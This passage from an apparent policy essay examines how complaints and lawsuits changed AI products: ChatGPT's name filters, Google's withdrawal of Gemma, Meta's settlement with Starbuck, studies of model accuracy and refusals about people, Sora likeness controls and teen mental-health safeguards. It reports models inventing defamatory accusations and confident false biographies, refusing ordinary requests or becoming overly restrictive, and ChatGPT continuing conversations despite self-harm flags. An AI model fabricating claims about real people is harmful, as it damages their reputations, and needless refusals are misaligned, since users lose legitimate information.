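One resolved complaint shows how little an ordinary person may get. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns someone who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of any personal data it had used in training. Dissatisfied with the reply, the person complained to the Dutch regulator that October. The Irish Commission took over the complaint in April 2024 and wrote to OpenAI that September. OpenAI sent a fuller answer three weeks later, sixteen months after the original request.

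The person was still unhappy and objected to the use of their data for training. OpenAI said it had searched its training data for the person's verified e-mail address and found nothing, and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs. The regulator asked the person to get in touch if they were not satisfied with this, heard nothing, and closed the case as amicably resolved. Perhaps the person was satisfied by then, but after nearly two years they may have given up.

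The regulator's letter clearly made a difference, because OpenAI answered it much faster than it had dealt with the individual. But neither the individual nor Holmen got a quick change to the product, as Scorza apparently did. That isn't necessarily a loss for Holmen, because the change would have meant living with a block on his name.

### Better and worse ways to fix an answer

In an earlier case, about a person whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong, OpenAI told noyb that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts. That makes its choice of a filter in 2023 easier to understand. Developers now have better options, though all of them have drawbacks.

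| Response | What users lose | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a source or improve retrieval | Very little | The model may misread a page or answer without searching |
| Train the model to answer accurately | Nothing, if it works | The error may return when a user words the question differently |
| Train the model to decline | Some true answers | Users may not realise that anything is missing |
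| Remove documents before the next training run | Whatever the model would have learned from them | The model can still invent things |
| Block the name | Every answer that contains it | Namesakes suffer, and variants of the name get through |
| Withdraw the product | Everything it offered | Other versions may remain available |

Retrieval is usually the best option for the public, because it replaces a guess with something users can check. It probably helped Holmen. But it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Google's AI Overviews also draw on web pages, and they have still added accusations that the pages did not contain. Retrieval also doesn't change answers already given, and Holmen's original conversation still existed when noyb complained.

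Fine-tuning can change many related answers at once. Zittrain describes how developers ask experts to provoke bad answers before release and then write better ones, in the hope that the model will generalise to similar questions. A developer could use the same method to teach a model to discuss a professor's books but not to guess about misconduct allegations. It could also go further and train the model to say very little about the professor, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which it had done.

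The name filter was at least easy to notice. It produced an error message, so people discovered it and OpenAI had to explain itself. If the company had instead trained ChatGPT to give a dull two-sentence biography of Turley, he might never have noticed. Zittrain wants developers to disclose such interventions and gives the Lumen archive of takedown requests as an example, but no comparable archive exists for chatbots.

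Many people who ask a company to delete their data want it to remove the facts about them, but this is hard to do completely. OpenAI told the Irish complainant that its training data has no index of people. The company can search for a specific identifier, such as an e-mail address, but this will not find every passage that mentions the person. Researchers are also developing ways to remove particular facts from a trained model, known as machine unlearning, but these methods can leave traces of the information or make the model less accurate on related subjects.

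Deleting documents is the wrong remedy for most hallucinations. No document reported that Holmen had killed his children, so there was nothing to delete. Removing accurate documents about him could even make matters worse, because the model would have fewer reliable sources and might generate another false claim.

### Google withdraws Gemma

Gemma is a family of Google models intended mainly for software developers. In autumn 2025, someone asked it whether Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had been accused of rape. Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* reports that Gemma invented an accusation by a nonexistent state trooper, set during an election campaign, and supplied links that did not support it.

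Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, called the answer defamation and demanded to know how Google would prevent a repeat. Whitwam (2025) says in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* that she published the letter on a Friday and that Google announced within hours that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models.

Google said that people who were not developers had been using AI Studio to ask Gemma factual questions, which it had never intended. That may be true, but they had presumably been doing so before the letter as well, and the timing suggests that the letter mattered. Senator Marsha Blackburn was not satisfied, and in her office's press release the following Monday, *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), she accused Google of a long history of smearing conservatives.

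As with ChatGPT's filter, the restriction did not apply to developers, who could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface. The invented accusation could therefore still appear in other companies' products. AI Studio's users lost Gemma for every purpose, including questions unrelated to Blackburn. This probably did little harm, because Gemma was a minor product and Google offers more capable models. Withdrawing Gemini in the same way would harm the public far more.

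### Meta takes on a plaintiff as an adviser

Robby Starbuck filed his first lawsuit over AI output in April 2025 against Meta, whose chatbot had linked him to the riot at the US Capitol. He asked for more than $5 million, according to Eulerpool's *Meta agrees with Robby Starbuck on collaboration for politically neutral AI* (2025). The two sides settled that August without disclosing the financial terms.

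Meta and Starbuck disclosed that he would advise the company. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* describes the role as working with Meta's product policy team to reduce political bias and hallucinations. Starbuck told an interviewer that he had already talked to Meta's managers and engineers about how they train their models.

Starbuck, an activist, could have won damages in court for a false statement about himself, but defamation law gives nobody a right to change how a chatbot discusses politics. A settlement can include whatever both sides agree to, and his settlement with Meta gave him a way to influence answers on subjects unrelated to his claim. As an adviser he does not make the decisions, and Meta may have wanted to change its model's politics anyway. In a joint statement with Starbuck, quoted by KION, Meta's head of global affairs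 said the company had already made "tremendous strides" on accuracy and bias since it began talking to him.

Neither side published any measurements to support that statement. If Meta reduced hallucinations in general, Starbuck's lawsuit helped many people who could never have brought one. If Meta mainly made its chatbot more careful about Starbuck and the causes he cares about, the benefit was much narrower, and users may have received less frank answers on those subjects.

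### Complaints that apparently changed nothing

Many complainants report no such results. Starbuck says that Google's tools kept generating false accusations of crimes after his letters, Keene says that an error came back after Google had apologised for it, and the Munich plaintiffs got no answer to their cease-and-desist letter. Blocking a name is easy, so if developers always chose the easiest way to reduce their legal risk, Google would have blocked these names long before anyone sued.

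Google may have tried to correct the answers and failed, as the employee who corresponded with Starbuck said she had. Or the complaints may have stayed with lawyers who could not change the product, or Google may have thought the claims too weak to act on. It may also have been unwilling to suppress true information about people in the news, which would be to its credit.

These accounts come from people who are suing, so they are bound to overstate how often complaints fail. Someone whose complaint works has no reason to sue, nor does a developer have any reason to announce that it corrected an answer. There could be very few of these unpublicized successes, or thousands.

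Blackburn and Starbuck both complained in 2025 that a Google model had invented sexual misconduct allegations against them. Google responded to Blackburn within hours of her publishing her letter, while Starbuck says he was still finding new falsehoods two months after his. One obvious explanation is Blackburn's power as a senator. Another is that Starbuck's complaint was about Gemini, one of Google's most important products, while Blackburn's was about Gemma, which Google could remove from a single website while losing little.

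## Which people end up protected

Senator Blackburn and Robby Starbuck got results from Google and Meta, but both are well known, and two successes are poor evidence of how models treat everyone else. A model can protect someone by making fewer false statements about them, declining to discuss them, or refusing to generate pictures and videos of them. A chatbot that will not discuss a shopkeeper, for example, cannot defame her. The same person can be well protected in one of these ways and poorly in another. An actor whose life story chatbots get right may still find fake videos of himself online.

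### False statements

A model can be accurate about someone only if it has learned enough about them in training or looks them up. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) measured how much models had learned about different people by testing them without web search. They gave 36 models the names of 4,685 people, companies, software tools and other entities, each with a short description such as a job and an employer. Another AI model checked whether each answer contained at least one specific, correct fact that the description did not reveal.

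| Group | Average share of the 36 models that passed |
|---|---|
| Authors listed on the safety report for OpenAI's GPT-5 | 9% |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Computer science faculty | 55% |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of AI | 100% |

Many of the people near the top of this table are very accomplished. Li and Shi conclude that models learn about people mostly through things that have their own names, such as papers, methods or software, and winning a medal does not produce such a thing.

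A model that knows little about a person can avoid defaming them by saying so. Li and Shi invited the models to answer "unknown," and many did so for obscure people, but some always produced a confident biography instead. Some of the worst answers were entirely invented biographies of little-known researchers with common names. For people and things together, the judge could not confirm any specific fact in about a third of the answers other than "unknown." The share of false answers is lower, because some of these answers were vague but true.

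The same study covered 258 news events, ranked by page views. For the least viewed tenth, 61% of answers passed and 12% were "unknown." The other 27% contained neither an admission of ignorance nor any real knowledge. For the most viewed tenth, only 4% of answers were like this. The trend may differ for people, but it would be surprising if it were reversed.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that accuracy rose more steeply with fame in LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from 2024. Only 5% of its answers were correct for the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers, against 52% for those with the most. Errors that build on things the model has learned about a subject became more common with fame, rising from 1% to 14% of answers, so a tool that only flags answers about obscure subjects would miss them. The test also covered subjects other than people, and larger models do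 much better.

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined a database built by asking a model for facts about one subject, then about everything those facts mentioned, and so on. Subjects further from the starting point were less likely to appear in Wikidata, a public database, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly constant, at about 75% overall. It was highest for people and places. However, the model generated the names itself, and may have generated mostly names it had information about. The finding therefore may not apply when a user supplies the name, as when an employer asks about a job applicant.

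### Why obscure people are more exposed

When a model has seen little about a person, it tends to fill the gaps with details typical of similar people. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, explains that models often lump rarely mentioned people together and may invent details when the question gives little context. The details may also come from a better-known person with the same name, which is apparently why a search engine's AI summary falsely described a professor as a convicted terrorist.

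*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) measures this second problem with a ratio:

R = HR / RR

Here RR is how often the model gives the better-known fact when that fact is correct, and HR is how often it gives the same fact when asked about the lesser-known subject. Suppose a model correctly mentions a well-known fraudster's conviction in 90% of answers about him, and attributes it to an obscure accountant of the same name in 45% of answers about her. R, which is HR divided by RR, is then 0.5. If R were 1, the model would attribute the conviction to her as often as to him.

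More text about the accountant should help but may not be enough. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked models to choose between them. Across eight set-ups without web access, the models chose wrongly 2.5% to 37.2% of the time. They made many of these errors even though they had answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

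Some measures that reduce legal risk could also make models less accurate about obscure people. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) presents a method for stopping a large model from reproducing copyrighted text by keeping its output close to that of a much smaller model with less copyright risk. The developer sets a limit on how far the two outputs may differ. In biography-writing tests, a tight limit reduced accuracy for everyone. Loosening the limit quickly restored accuracy for people whom the training data mentions often. Accuracy for rarely mentioned people recovered more slowly and levelled off much lower, because the large model was already unreliable about them. A developer who adopts this method to avoid suits by publishers could therefore end up with more errors about people who have no part in those suits.

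Fame also carries a risk, because models insert famous people into answers where they don't belong. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that a model that hasn't learned who directed a film may name a better-known director instead. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and estimates that AI invented at least 146,932 of those that appeared in 2025. It also found that the invented references disproportionately credit male scholars and scholars who are already prominent. Undeserved credit for a paper does little harm to a reputation, but the same tendency could lead a model to link a well-known person to a crime. Something like this may have happened to Mark Walters, the broadcaster whom ChatGPT inserted into its account of a lawsuit about a gun-rights group.

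Famous people may be the subject of more false statements in total, even if each answer about them is more reliable, because users ask about them far more often. If users ask about a head of state 50 million times a year and the model makes a damaging error in one answer in 10,000, it produces 5,000 such errors. If they ask about an obscure person 50 times a year and the model makes a damaging error in 10% of its answers, it produces five. But readers have other sources on the head of state and will probably doubt a strange accusation. The five people who read errors about the obscure person may include a landlord and an employer who have no other information to check them against.

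Fame also depends on where a person lives. *PolitNuggets* (2026), which tests how well AI agents can research the careers of public officials, warns that these agents may under-represent politicians from outside the United States and the English-speaking world. A minister in a country with little coverage in English could end up less protected than an American mayor.

### Who finds out

Obscure people are also less likely to discover an error about themselves, because models seldom mention them unless a user asks for them by name. *Who Gets Named* (2026) tested whether models with web access would name any of 939 professionals taken from public LinkedIn search results. Only 26 appeared in an answer. The other 913 may have lost some potential clients, and strangers were also unlikely to come across a falsehood about them and tell them.

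A person checking for errors has to know which chatbot to ask. Li and Shi found that models' answers differed most for little-known academics and winners of student competitions, so someone who gets "unknown" from one chatbot cannot assume that another will give the same answer. When Li and Shi rephrased their question, about one verdict in ten changed, mostly for people at the edge of a model's knowledge.

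The gap may be narrowing. Li and Shi paired real people and things with invented ones and asked three leading models from 2026 which they knew more about. In 684 such comparisons, a model chose the invented one only once. Newer models also recognise more of the real ones. But these tests explicitly allowed the models to say that they recognised nobody, and few users offer that option when they ask whether a babysitter has a criminal record.

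Prominent people seem to be better protected from false statements, mostly because other people have written more about them. There is no sign that suing makes a model more accurate about the person who sues.

### Refusals to discuss a person

The largest relevant study, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), suggests that refusals depend mainly on geography. If fear of complaints were the main reason, models should refuse most often to discuss people who are ready to sue. The study used 156,486 answers to a simple request to say something about a named person. Its sample contained 2,371 political figures, including politicians, diplomats, activists and military officers. The researchers tested 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel in the six official UN languages, or as many as each model supported.

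Noels and colleagues measured two kinds of censorship, a word they use whether or not anyone intended the result. "Hard censorship" is a refusal, which may be an error message, a stock reply or a response the model composed itself. An error message or stock reply suggests that separate software blocked the answer, as with ChatGPT's name filter, while a composed refusal more likely comes from training. "Soft censorship" is an omission, which they counted when a model left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned, using lists of international crimes, human rights and UN development goals.

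Only 3.3% of the answers were refusals. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, had the highest refusal rate of the Western models. It refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

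Gemini's pattern of refusals is compatible with a fear of lawsuits, since an American politician can easily sue an American company. But much of the rest does not fit that explanation. DeepSeek refused to discuss Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese dissident who died in 2017 and so cannot sue. Some responses marked as refusals were not evasive. For example, Gemini was marked as refusing when it pointed out that two famous people were named Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut.

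Omissions are harder to interpret than refusals. The models commonly accused 310 figures from developed countries outside the United States of a crime. GPT-4o failed to mention a widely reported crime for 9% of them. Claude, YandexGPT and the Chinese model Wenxiaoyan omitted more than most, but they also wrote shorter answers, which may explain some of the omissions. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out a good deal about them, so a study that counted only refusals would have made it look quite open.

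The measure can also miss omissions caused by legal risk, because it treats the other models' answers as the standard for what a model should mention. If most developers trained their models to avoid an accusation because the accused person was known to sue, fewer than 80% of the models would mention it, and leaving it out would not count as an omission for any of them.

The study also cannot show whether fame leads to more refusals. Everyone in the sample had a Wikipedia article in all six languages, so even the least known were international figures. Even so, 8.8% of the answers did not match the right person, more than twice the refusal rate. For example, when asked about a political figure named Dmitry Pavlov, the Israeli model Jamba described a professional boxer.

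### One candidate and not the other

Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, came across a difference in how a model treated two equally famous people. They used answers that models gave almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign when asked to predict what share of voters would view each candidate favourably. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, made the prediction for Donald Trump but declined to make it for Kamala Harris, with the stated aim of not influencing politics.

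Trump has won large settlements from media companies, so a model that protected litigious people should have refused to forecast his popularity and agreed to forecast Harris's. One old model did the opposite, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave no usable forecast for either candidate. A forecast of someone's popularity is hardly defamatory, though, and Parikh and colleagues suspect that the refusals came from rules against election misinformation. The old model's inconsistency shows that models can treat two people differently for reasons unrelated to who is likelier to sue, but it doesn't show that developers favoured Harris.

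### Default rules for private people

Some developers try to protect private people before anyone complains. Before releasing the open model Apertus 1.5 in October 2026, its developers ran two tests of whether it would defame private people (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). In one, they used a two-stage prompt to try to get the model to invent a lawsuit involving a real private individual. In the other, they looked for biographies that clearly identified a private person but got parts of their life wrong. The model refused in the vast majority of cases. The remaining answers carried disclaimers or were too vague to be reasonably connected with a real person, although the results varied a lot with the language and the name.

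A politician's career is a legitimate subject for a chatbot but a private person's life often isn't, which is close to the opposite of favouring prominent people. *PolitNuggets* applies the same distinction to research, limiting its test to public officials because their careers are a matter of public record and because the same methods could be used to profile private individuals.

Some rules protect public figures and private individuals equally. Under the defamation standard in *AILuminate* (2025), from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes tests for AI systems, a model fails if it makes a verifiably false statement that is likely to injure a living person's reputation. It may repeat damaging information that appears to be true, so the standard gives developers no reason to avoid discussing a person's real misconduct. The standard also permits false and damaging statements about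 people who have been dead for at least 25 years.

A general rule also changes the earlier calculation of when blocking saves money. Blocking one unknown person's name lost money because it cost $500 to set up and avoided only $2 in expected claims. But a developer can train a model once to be careful about private people in general. Suppose this costs $1 million a year and makes the model decline every question about ten million unknown people, each the subject of 50 queries worth one cent apiece. The developer loses $5 million in answers, which brings the total cost to $6 million, but avoids $20 million in expected claims.

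If each claim cost $200,000, the rule would save money only above 30 claims a year, and American courts have received far fewer than that so far. Lawsuits alone therefore probably don't explain why models are cautious about private people. European privacy law, concern about stalking and ordinary decency are other plausible reasons.

A rule against discussing private people deprives users of useful information. A homeowner has good reason to ask whether a regulator has disciplined a builder, and may hire a dishonest one if the model refuses to answer. An honest competitor may also lose work if the model won't mention her qualifications.

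Nobody appears to have published an audit that asks models the same questions about comparable public and private people. The available evidence suggests that default refusals benefit private people more, while special treatment for named individuals goes to people with some public profile. So the claim doesn't hold for refusals in general, but it has somewhat more support for name filters such as ChatGPT's.

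### Control over a face or a voice

The best support for the claim comes from images and video. On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates realistic video with sound, along with an app for sharing the results (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025). Users could record their own face and voice as a "cameo," which OpenAI later called a "character," and decide who could put them in videos.

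OpenAI said in *Launching Sora responsibly* that people could at any time withdraw permission to use their likeness, and that it would take measures to block depictions of public figures who had not used the feature for granting it. Living people thus had to opt in. Dead celebrities had no such protection, and *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a legal and ethical commentary, describes how users flooded the app with videos of historical figures.

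Martin Luther King Jr. was a favourite subject of Sora users. WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* describes videos in which he used crude or racist language, stole from a grocery store and fled from the police. His daughter Bernice King objected to what she called a "demeaning, disjointed" use of his image (Gutierrez, 2025, in Fortune). On 16 October, just over two weeks after the launch, OpenAI paused all videos of him. It acted after complaints from King's estate, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025).

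OpenAI acknowledged a strong free-speech interest in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. In the same statement, quoted in CP24's *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025), it said that "authorized representatives or estate owners" could ask it to block a dead person's likeness. The block on King's likeness covered respectful videos as well as insulting ones, so a teacher could no longer use Sora to show King giving one of his speeches, even with accurate words.

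Sora should have blocked videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of the television series *Breaking Bad*, from the start, because he was alive and had not opted in. Users made them anyway while the app was still invitation-only. Cranston complained to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails After Pressure*. On 20 October he, the union, OpenAI and several leading talent agencies issued a joint statement.

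OpenAI strengthened its controls and promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). The right to decide whether and how Sora could simulate them was meant for all individuals, not only actors, so Cranston's complaint may have helped people who had never heard of the dispute.

Neither Cranston nor King's estate needed to sue, but both could have credibly threatened to, because many American states recognise a right of publicity. This right lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness, and in some states it passes to their heirs. Although fame makes defamation harder to prove, it usually strengthens a publicity claim because a famous person's likeness is worth more.

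### People without an estate or an agent

In theory, a living private person had much the same right as Cranston. Obscurity also gave some protection. A user who typed in a neighbour's name would probably get a stranger's face, because the model had no information about the neighbour's appearance. The risk came from users who had a photograph or recording of the person.

AI video companies can protect celebrities more easily than private people, because they can compile a list of famous names and faces and check new videos against it, but have no such list of everyone else. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes stricter moderation for uploaded images that include children or young-looking people, which doesn't require the company to know who they are. For an unknown adult, much depends on whether the uploader is honest about having permission.

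A private person also has to find the video. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs SAG-AFTRA, told NPR that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News, 2025). If that is true of film studios, a schoolteacher has little chance of finding a fake. OpenAI put a visible watermark on its videos at launch and kept search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. These could help prove where a fake came from, but the search tools were internal, so a victim would need OpenAI's cooperation to use them.

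Someone who found a fake could revoke access to their own character, if they had made one, or complain to OpenAI and wait for its promised response. People in the European Union could also complain to a data protection authority, although that can take a long time, as Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint about ChatGPT shows. Otherwise they would need a lawyer.

Relatives of a dead private person had the weakest position. In its statement, OpenAI referred to public figures and their families, and to representatives and estate owners. King's estate is a permanent organisation that manages his legacy, but most families have nothing like it, and a daughter might not know whether she counted as her dead father's authorised representative.

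These rules did not last long. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the app became unavailable on 26 April. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a shift towards business products. In its statement in CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, the company also cites growing demand for computing, and says the Sora research team is continuing its work on simulation for robotics. Complaints about likenesses do not seem to have been the reason.

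Closing the Sora app did not remove videos that people had already copied elsewhere. Critics said the people harmed had no proper redress (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*). The Information has since reported in *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* that OpenAI may bring the model back, in which case it is unclear whether King's estate would have to ask again.

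Prominent people with good representation clearly did better at protecting their likenesses. The formal rules were fairly equal for living people, but Cranston had a union and talent agencies to negotiate for him, and King's estate got his likeness blocked within weeks. The evidence comes from one product that lasted about seven months, and nobody has measured how quickly OpenAI answered complaints from ordinary users.

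### Do moderately known people gain most?

The earlier calculation predicted that developers would mainly block moderately well-known people who complain. ChatGPT's list of blocked names fits this prediction reasonably well, since it included a mayor and two law professors but no head of state. But the list was short, and only some of the people on it are known to have complained.

Sora's protection of King and Cranston does not fit the prediction, because both are far too famous. The prediction assumed that a developer loses a little money whenever it declines a request. A chatbot that won't discuss the president drives users away, but a Sora user who couldn't make a video of King could make one of something else, so OpenAI probably lost almost nothing. If the value of each declined request is zero, the number of requests no longer matters, and blocking is worthwhile for anyone whose expected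 claims exceed the $500 it costs to set up a block. Fame then no longer helps keep a subject available to the public, and only makes a complaint more costly to ignore.

The prediction works even less well for accuracy, where complaints seem to matter little. Moderately known people may be in the worst position. There is enough text about a councillor or a professor for a model to attempt an answer, but perhaps not enough to get it right. Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and James Keene roughly fit this description. Nobody has tested the idea directly, and these cases are a biased sample, since people with some public profile are the most likely to find an error and publicise it.

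A block is also of doubtful benefit to a law professor who wants readers or a mayor who wants votes, because both depend on people being able to look them up. It is less of a problem for a head of state, who doesn't need a chatbot to be known, or for a private person, who may prefer not to be known.

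## Which topics lawsuits have made more restricted

When OpenAI blocked Jonathan Turley's name, ChatGPT still answered questions about other people. A lawsuit over a subject can affect far more people, because a developer sued over one user's death can't know who the next vulnerable user will be. Its precautions have to cover everyone who raises the subject, or at least everyone who seems young or distressed. Suicide, professional advice, and copyrighted characters and lyrics have all led to lawsuits or legal threats, but developers have responded quite differently.

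### Suicide and mental health

Character.AI offers chatbots that play fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Seltzer III, who had come to confide in one of its chatbots. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Ruggeri (2025) approaches the Raine case through product liability in *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens*. According to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, the two families make almost the same claims: defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive marketing.

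Adam Raine had talked to ChatGPT about his depression. *OpenAI announces parental controls for ChatGPT after teen suicide lawsuit* cites court documents that list 377 messages flagged for self-harm content and 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as Adam made. If those figures are right, OpenAI's software detected the danger, but the conversations continued.

The main events since then fall in this order.

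| Date | Legal and political pressure | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI later adds a stricter model for under-18s and tools for parents |
| August 2025 | 44 state attorneys general write to AI companies (25th); the Raines sue OpenAI (26th) | ChatGPT starts suggesting breaks during long sessions |
| September 2025 | | OpenAI announces a 120-day safety plan and introduces parental controls |
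| October 2025 | California passes a chatbot law (13th) | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model (3rd); Sam Altman promises to relax restrictions (14th) |
| November 2025 | | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s |
| December 2025 | Attorneys general send a second letter | |
| January 2026 | | OpenAI says it will estimate users' ages and treat likely minors differently |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
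| August 2026 | | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI (14th), then Texas (23rd) | |

OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company was already working on emotional distress when it launched GPT-5, nearly three weeks before the suit. The lawsuit probably made OpenAI move faster on a problem it knew about.

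Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower "reasoning" model, which the company said followed safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI also adjusted the software that blocks dangerous answers. The company admits in *Helping people when they need it most* that this software had let some answers through because it rated them as less serious than they were, and that safeguards could break down in long conversations.

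On 14 October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, acknowledged that these changes had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, and he did not give lawsuits as a reason.

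Altman also said that OpenAI now had better tools and could relax the restrictions in most cases. Senator Josh Hawley disputed that ChatGPT had been restrictive at all. In a reply quoted in Sherwood News' *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues*, he asked whether being restrictive was why it had recommended that children harm themselves. Both may have been right, since a chatbot can be too cautious with most users and still fail a few in serious danger.

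Altman promised that verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December 2025, but OpenAI repeatedly postponed the feature. It still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The delay affects lawful material for adults, and one likely reason for it is the difficulty of keeping minors out.

The October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model seems to have made its answers better rather than just fewer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that more than 170 mental health experts helped the company teach the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and point people towards professional care. Answers that fell short of OpenAI's standard became 65% to 80% less common. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*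 reports that, in tests, the share of answers that met the standard rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 27% to 92% for psychosis. These scores measure how often the model met OpenAI's standard, so they don't show how many harmless conversations became stilted or ended early.

Character.AI went much further. It first responded to Garcia's suit with a separate model for teenagers, but from 25 November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. They can still use the service to make stories and videos. The ban removed the kind of relationship that Garcia blames for her son's death, along with many harmless conversations. Public Knowledge would have preferred a safer model for teenagers to a ban. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, and there is no sign that Character.AI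 has since relaxed the rule.

### ChatGPT for Teens and the states' lawsuits

OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT but gave them a different version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version applies extra safeguards to subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders, violence and explicit sex. It should not use romantic language with a teenager or imply that it has feelings. Parents with linked accounts can receive alerts in some high-risk situations. OpenAI moves users into this version automatically if they say they are teenagers or its software estimates that they are under 18, so adults whom the software misjudges are restricted too.

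The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* is the best available evidence of what changed. The institute, part of the family media group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with teen accounts shortly before the launch and ran the same prompts again afterwards, more than 4,000 in all. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but after the launch it failed to refer testers to crisis services in more than one in four cases that warranted it. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

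Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the testers told ChatGPT that they were 13. OpenAI says the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026). The institute behind the tests takes money from AI companies, including some whose products it assesses, so it is not an obvious opponent of the industry. It wants OpenAI to keep everyone under 18 off ChatGPT until the product is safe, a far larger restriction than any OpenAI has adopted.

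Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued on 1 June 2026 for product liability, negligence and deceptive practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal warnings. The attorney general's office had also opened a criminal investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with a man who shot people at Florida State University.

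Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia then sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. The states cite suicide, violence, delusions and bad medical advice, and also object to the collection of children's data. Texas sued nine days later. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) notes that OpenAI competes with Elon Musk, who is backing the Texas attorney general's campaign for the US Senate.

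A company accused of deception can promise less about safety without changing any of its answers, an option that a company accused of defamation lacks. But the eight states suing OpenAI are asking the courts to order changes in how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such demands can succeed, as when Meta agreed in August 2026 to stronger child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

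The October suits came too late to have caused the August changes, but Florida's suit and the attorneys general's two letters may have contributed. The first letter mostly concerned sexual conversations with children (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*, 2025). In the second, the attorneys general demanded better quality control and other safeguards for vulnerable users (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, 2025). *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it's hurting kids* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that everything in the eight complaints may predate the teen version. The states respond that the new version may be no less dangerous.

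These lawsuits stand to benefit different people than Starbuck's or Walters's. The Raines were not famous, and most of the changes that followed their suit apply to strangers who will never sue.

### Whether liability makes chatbots worse at preventing suicide

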